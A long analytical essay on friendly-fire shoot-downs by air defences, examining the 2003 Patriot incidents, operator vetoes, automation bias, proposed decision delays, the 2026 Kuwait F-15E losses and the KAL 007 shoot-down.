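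The choice of threshold can enter a system at several points, including how broad the classification criteria are, which mode the crew leaves the computer in, and what instructors say about hesitating. In Iraq the coalition feared chemical warheads. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American Secretary of Defense, it therefore wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude and defend large areas. This judgement about C_miss reached the crews as an altitude requirement.

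Senior officers sometimes acknowledge the trade-off in public. In April 2003, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, told a press conference that his forces had taken every measure against friendly fire losses, but that battlefield conditions did not always allow them to be eliminated (Burnham, *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated*). He did not say how many losses would be too many.

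After the war, two outside analysts implicitly disagreed about the ratio. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former chief weapons tester, told SpaceNews that Patriot operators could probably have more say in the decision to fire without adding much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried that big changes would slow future operations, and said Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. In effect, Coyle was asking for a higher C_wrong, or at least for better evidence before a shot, and Spring was defending a high C_miss. Data could narrow their disagreement about the delay but would not settle what values to give C_wrong and C_miss.

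The ratio should be set by someone responsible for both battery crews and pilots, because a battery commander firing in self-defence mostly sees the danger to her crew and an air force general mostly sees the danger to his pilots. The theatre commander or a minister could state the ratio openly, for example by accepting one wrong engagement for every three missiles stopped, and let engineers work out which criteria achieve it.

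### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Even a very accurate classifier gives mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. In the 30 days of major combat in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). The Defense Science Board called this a 4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio.

If the system recognised every missile but mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile (a hypothetical error rate), it would raise 41 false alarms and 9 real ones. Only 18% of its alarms would be right, even though it had classified 99.9% of the friendly flights correctly. A crew that needed to be 75% sure could not fire on such an alarm alone.

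The table varies the error rate. Its last column solves the formula for the cost ratio at which a crew could justify firing at every alarm.

| Sorties mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right | How many times as bad a missed engagement must be as a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% | 46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% | 0.46 |
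| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% | 0.22 |

Meeting the 0.75 threshold would allow three false alarms in the whole month, or about one for every 13,700 sorties.

The number of sorties only roughly measures the number of chances to make a mistake. Many flights never came near a battery, and UPI (2003) describes "airborne highways" that the military laid out to organise the crowded traffic. But a single flight could pass several batteries, each of which had to classify it again. The Defense Science Board put the possible Patriot observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. The number of real missiles is also slightly too low. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, reports six more Iraqi missiles that the batteries left alone because of where they would land. Counting all fifteen raises the 18% to 27%.

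The last row of the table has the same number of errors as the war itself, in which Patriots fired at nine real missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. That 82% record would pass the 0.75 test, but accuracy differed between categories of target. The computer had classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile, so nine of the ten engagements in that category were correct. It had classified the other as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, so the only engagement in that category was wrong. These numbers are tiny, but they show why each category needs its own threshold. Evidence that justifies firing at a supposed ballistic missile may be much too weak for a kind of weapon that the enemy hardly uses.

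Base rates also change by the hour. An alarm is more likely to be real just after warning of a missile launch than on a quiet night, and a fixed rule cannot account for this. The problem has persisted since the Iraq war. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three more in March 2026, during Iranian attacks, to Kuwaiti air defences.

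### Patriot before the war

When a Patriot is switched from semi-automatic to automatic mode, the operator no longer authorises each engagement but supervises the system and can veto its engagements. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some interest in having been right.

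According to Hawley, a contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for defending against long-range nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when a few mistakes would hardly have mattered. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to misclassify a track. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because Iraqi ballistic missiles were too fast for an operator to handle step by step. The Army came out of the war with more confidence in the mode than Hawley thought was justified.

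In 2003 the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to defend against ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A crew could therefore still shoot at an aircraft if the computer had labelled it as a missile.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The second was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

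The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile used worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met them, and an RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met them.

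IFF should have corrected the mistake. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment interrogated the Tornado but received no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Mode 1 might still have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded its codes at the battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, points out that the battery therefore relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

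The missing reply was also one of the criteria the computer used to classify the track as a missile. An operator who saw the missile symbol and then noticed that the track had not replied could easily have taken this as a second reason to fire, even though the symbol was already partly based on it.

The battery was operating autonomously, which in Army usage means it was cut off. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have let the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

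The board's summary says the crew launched the missile once the track had met the criteria, though it does not name the battery's mode. On this account, people decided to fire, and they followed the rules of engagement. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been frightening, since a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming. A simple threshold leaves out the option of waiting, and the crew's training had taught them to ignore it too.

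### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 fighter. The pilot mistook it for an Iraqi radar and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery* reported an announcement by U.S. Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, that the missile had damaged the radar and no Americans were reported hurt. A defence official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

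In this case a human pilot wrongly fired on a Patriot. His criterion was the radar lock itself, which he learned of from a cockpit warning. IFF could not help much because it does not identify a radar's owner. Airborne controllers could in principle have told him whose radar it was, but the published accounts do not record whether he asked anyone or how long he had. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on other aircrews who, after a Patriot radar locked on to them, released decoys and frantically called the controllers to get the lock stopped.

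The battery's actions are less certain. StrategyPage (2003), a thin source, reports that the crew was sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire with the radar and launcher left on automatic, and suggests that the software did not fire back because it recognised the F-16's IFF. The Register (2004) quotes a television reporter with the battery who remembered a flash of white light that everyone took for Iraqi mortars. If StrategyPage is right, the automatic system performed better than the pilot in this encounter, but the official statements do not confirm its account.

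Central Command called the Tornado and F-16 incidents "separate and distinct" but said it was considering procedural changes, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. For the pilots, though, the incidents were connected. A Patriot had killed a friendly crew less than two days before the F-16 incident, so a pilot who feared both Iraqi and American missiles had good reason to fire quickly. In this way, one wrong engagement can make another more likely by lowering someone else's threshold for firing.

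### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, an American navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that one of his main concerns when flying over Iraq was avoiding Patriots, UPI reported. On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him as he flew back to his aircraft carrier.

The earliest of three accounts of who fired is Central Command's, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which designated it as one. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. With each report the operators grew "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile, and the centre ordered the launch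 of two missiles.

According to Hawley, commanders told the batteries after the Tornado shoot-down to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could then stay in automatic mode without being able to fire, which gave people time for a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile for the interceptor to hit, and its seeker picked up White's aircraft instead.

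The last version comes from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. According to the report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

These accounts disagree about which human act was decisive. According to the Center for Naval Analyses, an operator carelessly authorised the engagement at the moment of action. In Hawley's version, nobody meant to authorise anything, and an order to prepare led the system to fire because of a setting that the director had forgotten or never known about. Central Command and Hawley may be describing the same order, with investigators recording its result and Hawley its purpose. Hawley's version is somewhat more persuasive because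 it fits the known change in launcher procedure and explains why an officer might fire without intending to, but it is the recollection of one man with a thesis about automation.

A working IFF could have cleared the track if, as one account holds, it was White's aircraft, but not if it was a ghost, because there would have been no aircraft to reply. Central Command's summary did not explain how operators confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

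Communications worked better here than for the Tornado, but arguably made things worse, because the operators seem to have treated a second radar's report as strong confirmation of the first. If two radars each independently mistook one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, both would be wrong about the same aircraft only once in a million. But Patriots share their software, and interference or an odd flight path can cause the same error in neighbouring radars. If the second radar nearly always repeats the first one's error, its report adds almost no evidence that the target is a missile.

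### What the inquiries concluded

Britain and the United States published their findings on the Tornado in May 2004. They agreed on most of the facts but differed in emphasis. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command traced the mistake to the aircraft's failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline.

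The British board listed the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors. Several others concerned the American side: classification criteria too broad for Iraq, rules of engagement that did not prevent a friendly aircraft from being shot at as a missile, hasty firing doctrine, missing Mode 1 codes and an isolated battery. The board also criticised misleading instructions to aircrew and flight routes planned without regard to the Patriots' positions. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

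Central Command cleared the crew because it had followed the rules, while the British board took this as a sign that something was wrong with the rules. Both can be right, but if a trained crew applies a threshold correctly and kills two allies, clearing the crew doesn't explain what was wrong with the threshold. The British findings go further towards explaining that.

Central Command again planned no discipline over the F/A-18 shootdown, although its inquiry found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary gave no details of the violations. An Army board had recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

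The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents and found three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators taught to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack that never came. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage.

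The report recommended more operator involvement and control. This is a sensible response to an accidental automatic launch, but it fits the Tornado case less well. By the British account, the operators were already involved. They had a minute to decide, a symbol showing a missile and no IFF response, and an extra approval step would have given them no new information. Narrower criteria, a working IFF or a link to the battalion would have changed the evidence they saw. A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told SpaceNews that the report validated that the system had performed as designed. If so, the fault was in the engagement threshold, which had been designed for a different war.

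### What changed

After White's death the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required them to get specific permission from its controlling authority for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, and Hawley writes that the requirement effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Within two weeks the coalition had gone from firing too readily to hardly being able to fire. (American rules had moved towards firing more readily after the Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, a missed engagement.) Iraq sent no more missiles for the batteries to shoot at, so the new threshold led to no losses. Hawley calls this luck, and reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

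Britain's fixes were mostly to its own aircraft and procedures. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would refit its whole Tornado GR4 fleet with new IFF equipment by mid-2007. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, as a backup to IFF.

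The US Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers the most important change. It added oversight to the decision to fire, included cases like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much and still moved people on before they became really proficient. Hawley writes that similar mistakes continued to occur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

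A later edition of the Army's air defence manual, quoted by Brookings, requires crews to engage aircraft in manual mode, to reduce the risk of shooting down friendly ones. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, the operator may choose the mode, and crews typically choose automatic. The manual-mode rule protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and, on Hawley's account, the track that led to White's death as a ballistic missile. Under the later rule, both would still be in categories that crews usually engage automatically.

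## Can a supervisor with seconds to act stop a wrong engagement?

When a Patriot computer in automatic mode mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the operator supervising it is the last person who can notice the error before launch. Her chances of stopping the engagement depend on how long she has, what she can see, and what the system does if she doesn't act.

### What happens when the operator does nothing?

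In semi-automatic mode, Patriot waits for the operator's consent before firing, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes the engagement. If nobody is at the console, a battery in semi-automatic mode never fires, but one in automatic mode can fire without supervision.

An unsure operator is harder to predict. If she has a veto, she will probably let the engagement go ahead, because she would have to act to stop it and then defend that decision if the missile turned out to be real. If the system waits for her consent, she ought to hold fire, but she may approve the shot out of fear. If she habitually approves whatever the computer recommends, the consent system does the same as the automatic one, a second or two later.

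The harm done when an operator doesn't respond in time depends on how many of the alarms are real. The hypothetical classifier raised 9 real alarms and 41 false ones in a month. Suppose the operator decides in time for 60% of alarms and is always right when she does, which is a generous assumption. The system's default determines what happens for the other 40%. The second row of the table shows a hypothetical mass attack instead, with 45 missiles and 5 false alarms.

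| Alarms | System waits for consent | System fires unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 missiles, 41 false alarms | about 4 missed engagements | about 16 wrong engagements |
| 45 missiles, 5 false alarms | 18 missed engagements | 2 wrong engagements |

When nobody answers an alarm, the system carries out its default. It should therefore fire by default only where it would be right to fire at all the unanswered alarms with no human involved. The test is the same as before, p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss), but p is now the share of real threats among the unanswered alarms. That share is probably lower than among alarms in general, since operators can confirm an obvious missile quickly and tend to freeze over an odd track. So officials can't justify an automatic mode by pointing to the supervisor. The mode has to be acceptable without her, even though she may veto some wrong engagements.

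Hawley accepts that some situations pass this test. In a mass missile attack, operators who insist on checking every track can be overwhelmed, and he counts trusting the machine too little as a failure, as well as trusting it too much. He criticises Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence a single engagement. Commanders in Iraq tried to make the system require consent by keeping the launchers on standby. But consent has to be given for a specific target, and an order to make launchers ready does not refer to any particular track. On Hawley's account, one such order led to the launch of a missile that nobody had meant to fire.

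### How long does the operator have?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations researchers Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated between them. Eleven are short-range systems that protect a ship or base as a last line of defence, eleven defend a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts relied on open sources such as manufacturers' marketing, ministry factsheets, think-tank reports and the defence press. They warn that the entries are only indicative, because many capabilities are secret, manufacturers use "autonomous" loosely, and outsiders seldom know the rules of engagement.

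In automatic mode, five of the short-range systems, including the Dutch-built Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The Russian S-400, which has a much longer range, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target and, if necessary, abort in that time. They also argue that decades of upgrades have gradually moved operators from active control to passive supervision, so governments have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding to.

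Six seconds is how quickly the machine can fire, but the operator may have longer to act. An airliner that appears 30 km away allows about 85 seconds for a decision, even if the battery's computer could fire in six. The operator loses the extra time only if the crew has left the automatic mode on. The catalogue is therefore better evidence against leaving that mode on unnecessarily than against having it.

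Bode and Watts also examined failures involving four types of air defence system, including the Patriot incidents and the cruiser USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. These cases show how supervision fails but not how often, because when an operator stops a wrong engagement there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry. Bode and Watts support a treaty that would make meaningful human control a legal obligation, and they published with Drone Wars UK, a campaigning organisation.

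Some who want such a treaty don't share their worry about air defence. To the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, two systems in the catalogue, the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, seemed to stay within acceptable limits. It pointed out that they work within tight parameters, target munitions and give a human the chance to override them. The first two are decent reasons, but the override is the weakest of the three, at least when an engagement lasts only six seconds.

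Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, so they sometimes have more time to stop a wrong engagement after launch. Suppose an aircraft 20 km away is flying straight at the battery at 250 metres per second and the interceptor travels at 1,000 metres per second. They meet after 16 seconds (20,000 m ÷ 1,250 m/s), and the operator can still abort for most of that time. Against a fast missile close to the battery, the extra time shrinks to a few seconds.

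### What else does a useful veto need?

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act, according to the British board of inquiry, and still fired. More time would have helped only if the information on their screen had changed.

Bode and Watts list three conditions for meaningful control of a particular engagement, besides the ability to abort. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is known to go wrong, understand the situation around her, and be able to question the system's conclusion. To question it, she needs information the system did not use, such as a flight plan or a call from civil air traffic control, because otherwise she can only check the conclusion against the evidence that produced it.

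Most of what is publicly known about how real crews fall short in stopping wrong engagements comes from a project that Major General Michael Vane started in 2004, after two of Patriot's eleven engagements in Iraq had killed friendly aircrew. Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent most of that summer and autumn reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and watching crews train and operate (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

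The effect of boredom is easy to underestimate. About 60 batteries made 11 engagements in 30 days of war, an average of one per battery every five and a half months. Hawley later wrote that it is unrealistic to expect anyone to sustain vigilance over an automated system. Operators who have only been watching are slower to notice when something happens and slower to take over.

His team found that the causes of the shoot-downs went well beyond the operators. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without much study of whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. Instructors drilled crews in set routines, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions at battery and battalion level. The Army's board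 of inquiry called the system too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

This reconstruction was made by people with a theory of automation, and it had no comparison group. Crews with the same training had also made nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles. The reconstruction makes a good case that the crews could not have used a veto well, but it doesn't estimate how many wrong engagements better crews would have stopped.

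*Automation bias* is the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's recommendation. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

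The participants were members of the public under no threat, and the experiment compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it can't show what effect a training course would have. Still, the result closely fits Hawley's account of the Army before 2003. A short course that covers what Patriot can do but leaves out its known mistakes might produce the kind of half-informed operator who trusts it most. Hawley wants crews to practise on hard cases over a long period, though he admits that simulators can't easily reproduce the extreme situations in which a human is needed.

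Operators also need permission to refuse an engagement. A Patriot operator in 2003 worked in an organisation that had told her to trust the system without question. If she vetoed an engagement and the missile was real, soldiers might die and everyone would know who had stopped the interceptor, whereas going along with a false alarm meant following procedure. The Army did not punish the Patriot crew that did so and shot down a Tornado. An Army board did recommend a reprimand for the officer who failed to abort the missile that hit the F/A-18. But a reprimand afterwards is a poor substitute for telling crews beforehand, and repeatedly, that their commander will back a good-faith veto, even if it proves wrong.

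Without these conditions, approval can become a formality. Hawley writes that American air defence systems operated for about twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and that officials were confident "a warm body at the system's control station" met it. British officials have used similarly loose language. In 2014 Lord Astor, answering a parliamentary question for the Ministry of Defence, said that a human had to authorise weapons release even for Phalanx, a gun that can detect and fire on incoming rockets by itself in automatic mode. For that mode, his answer holds only if switching the mode on counts as authorising every later burst, so it describes prior authorisation as though it were a decision about a target.

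### Would a five-second delay help?

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress set a minimum time for the human decision, with at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule would cover people and "platforms" such as aircraft and ships. It would exempt defences against incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it.

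Estimates of how much time a supervisor needs come mainly from experiments on drivers taking over from a self-driving car, because there is little research on weapons operators. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding improves with more time, up to about seven seconds, but not much after that. However, drivers can look directly at the road, while an operator in a control cabin sees symbols that the computer has already sorted.

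ARI's upper limit has weaker support. ARI cites research in which position updates that arrived ten seconds late made it harder to tell friend from enemy, and infers that waiting much longer than five seconds has drawbacks. But that research is about old information, and an operator who waits while the radar keeps updating gets newer information. The finding is therefore little help in deciding how long she should wait.

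ARI uses the Tornado as its main example and says the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British board put the time available for the decision at about a minute. If the board was right, the operator had roughly twelve times the proposed five-second minimum. ARI concedes that five seconds might not have saved the aircraft.

The exemption for munitions causes more trouble, although it is necessary. A missile flying at 700 metres per second covers 3.5 km in five seconds. In the earlier worked example, a battery that detects such a missile at 20 km has six seconds to decide, and one that detects it at 18 km has less than four, so a compulsory five-second wait would make the second battery too late to stop it. But the computer classifies the targets, and because of its mistakes in 2003, ARI's rule would have exempted the engagements that destroyed the Tornado and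 the F/A-18. Congress could tie the exemption to something the radar measures directly, such as a speed that no aircraft reaches. This might have protected the Tornado, but probably not the F/A-18 if interference had also given the false track a missile's speed.

ARI acknowledges that a five-second minimum will put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed. It replies that American forces already face delays from slow data links, and that commanders would have waivers. The point about data links is weak, because the new delay would add to the existing ones.

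But much of this disadvantage would fall outside air defence. A missile already in flight arrives at the same time whether or not the side that fired it makes its own crews wait. The enemy's speed matters when two sides, such as two warships or two fighters, are about to shoot at each other and whoever fires first probably wins. Commanders would surely waive the rule there. It would survive mainly where the enemy's speed makes little difference, such as when a battery is looking at an unidentified aircraft on its way home. The rule would be useful in those cases, but the crews usually have far more than five seconds already.

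A delay helps most when new evidence arrives during it, as it probably would have once the Tornado's flight path changed. This suggests holding fire until the last moment at which an interceptor can still reach its target in time. In the worked examples, that rule gives six seconds for the missile detected late and 85 for the airliner, and Congress doesn't need to choose a number. The drawback is that a battery that fires at the last moment has no time to see whether it missed and fire again. Losing the second shot is often acceptable against a lone unidentified track in crowded airspace, but usually not against a salvo.

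### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

A pilot who can fly up to an aircraft has advantages over anyone in a control cabin. He can check radio and radar information by eye, and no missile leaves his aircraft until he fires it. If a human decision at the moment of action reliably prevented mistakes, it should prevent them here.

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM said that day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian attacks and that the cause was under investigation. It did not say whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft.

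Three sources familiar with initial reports told the *Wall Street Journal* that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three US F-15Es, according to Rogoway's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and no longer considered ground fire the leading theory. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* instead reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot was responsible.

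The damage gives the fighter account some support. Video appeared to show one F-15E spinning down with its engines on fire and both tail fins gone, and every crew member survived. Rogoway and a former Air Force pilot interviewed by Air & Space Forces Magazine both think this suggests small, probably heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. Patriot's larger missiles would normally do more damage, though Rogoway doesn't rule out a weapon fired from the ground.

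The public official account has barely changed since. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relies on CENTCOM's report of friendly fire and identifies neither a shooter nor a cause. This is weak evidence that nobody knows, because the service works from open sources and cannot see classified damage assessments, as Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) explained about an earlier edition.

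Iran has offered its own explanation. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports a 17 June interview on Iranian state television with three masked men. They said they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, from two low-flying F-5 fighters, and that the raid so confused the Kuwaitis that one of their jets shot down the F-15Es. Iran has an obvious interest in this story, and Binnie describes the claim about a single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated. If the raid happened, though, a Kuwaiti pilot had more reason than usual to expect enemy aircraft.

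He had other reasons to be nervous. About 21 hours earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, and everyone defending the country the next morning knew what could happen if they missed an engagement. An Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. About twenty minutes before the strike, the soldiers had heard over loudspeakers that it was safe to leave their bunkers. Neither a consent system nor a veto could have stopped the drone, because there was no radar track for an operator to act on.

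If the account of the lone F/A-18 is correct, a human made the decision at the moment of action three times and was wrong each time. The former Air Force pilot said that a pilot in air defence should first interrogate the other aircraft's IFF and, without a friendly reply, go and identify it by eye. He added that the lack of a friendly reply would not justify a shot unless the aircraft also showed hostile intent. He found the incident "perplexing" because an F-15E is hard to mistake for anything Iran flies.

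The three decisions were probably not independent. Someone who has concluded that the leading aircraft is hostile will see its companions as hostile too, much as a second Patriot radar can repeat the first one's error, so asking the same person again adds little. The victims could not have objected in time, because a heat-seeking missile can arrive without warning. A controller who knew where the F-15Es were could have helped a good deal, but the press accounts do not say whether the pilot asked one.

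One case with an unconfirmed cause can't show that people do worse than machines, and if a Patriot was responsible, the lesson depends on which mode its crew was using. But the case does count against treating a human decision as a guarantee. So does the December 2024 incident in which the crew of the USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 by mistake. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a command investigation partly blamed rushed training and failed equipment. The most useful missing fact about Kuwait is whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. If they did, and the F/A-18 there received the right reply, its pilot fired despite having the evidence he needed. If they did not, he was missing the same evidence as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

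## What do shoot-downs of airliners show about decisions made below political level?

Air defence forces have shot down several airliners, even though an airliner should be easier to recognise than a fighter returning from a raid. It flies to a timetable, usually in a known corridor, and its pilots are in contact with a civil controller. Three of the cases left enough records to follow the decision almost minute by minute. As far as those records show, no head of government or minister decided to fire in any of them.

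### Korean Air Lines 007

Flight 007, a Boeing 747 with 269 people on board, left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983 and drifted off course. *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993) reports that it was 360 miles from its planned route when it was over the Soviet island of Sakhalin. *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*, a Christian Science Monitor article based on documents that Russia handed over in 1992, reports that the pilot did not know the plane was off course.

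According to the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* in the 1993 report by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, Soviet fighters tried and failed to intercept Korean Air Lines Flight 007 over the Kamchatka Peninsula between about 16:40 and 17:08 GMT in 1983. Fighters intercepted it from about 18:00, as it approached Sakhalin. One of them fired two missiles, and at least one hit the airliner at 18:26:02. The pilot had orders from ground command, which assumed that the aircraft was an American reconnaissance plane.

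About an hour and three-quarters passed between the first attempt to intercept the aircraft and the shot. A Soviet border law of 1982 let air defence units use weapons against an intruder that they could not otherwise stop. Their radar showed the aircraft's position but could not identify it. The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, could see it. He later told journalists that he had recognised a civil type, which he thought might be on military work, and that nobody on the ground had asked him about it. He fired his cannon as a warning, but the rounds did not glow in the dark, so the airliner's crew probably never saw them.

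Russia later gave ICAO recordings and transcripts of the calls between command centres, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. In one call, General Valery Kamensky of the Far East air defence command told General Anatoly Kornukov, who commanded a fighter base on Sakhalin, that they had to find out whether the aircraft was civilian. Kornukov dismissed the idea because the plane had flown over Kamchatka. He had reached a superior who raised the right question, but neither man made sure that anyone answered it.

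The officers hurried because the aircraft was about to leave Soviet airspace, which was a poor reason. If it was a reconnaissance plane, letting it go would have meant some lost secrets and embarrassment for the Soviet Union, a small C_miss compared with the risk of killing everyone aboard an airliner. The officers' own C_miss was larger, because American naval aircraft had flown over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils that April and the air defence command had reportedly punished officers for letting them go.

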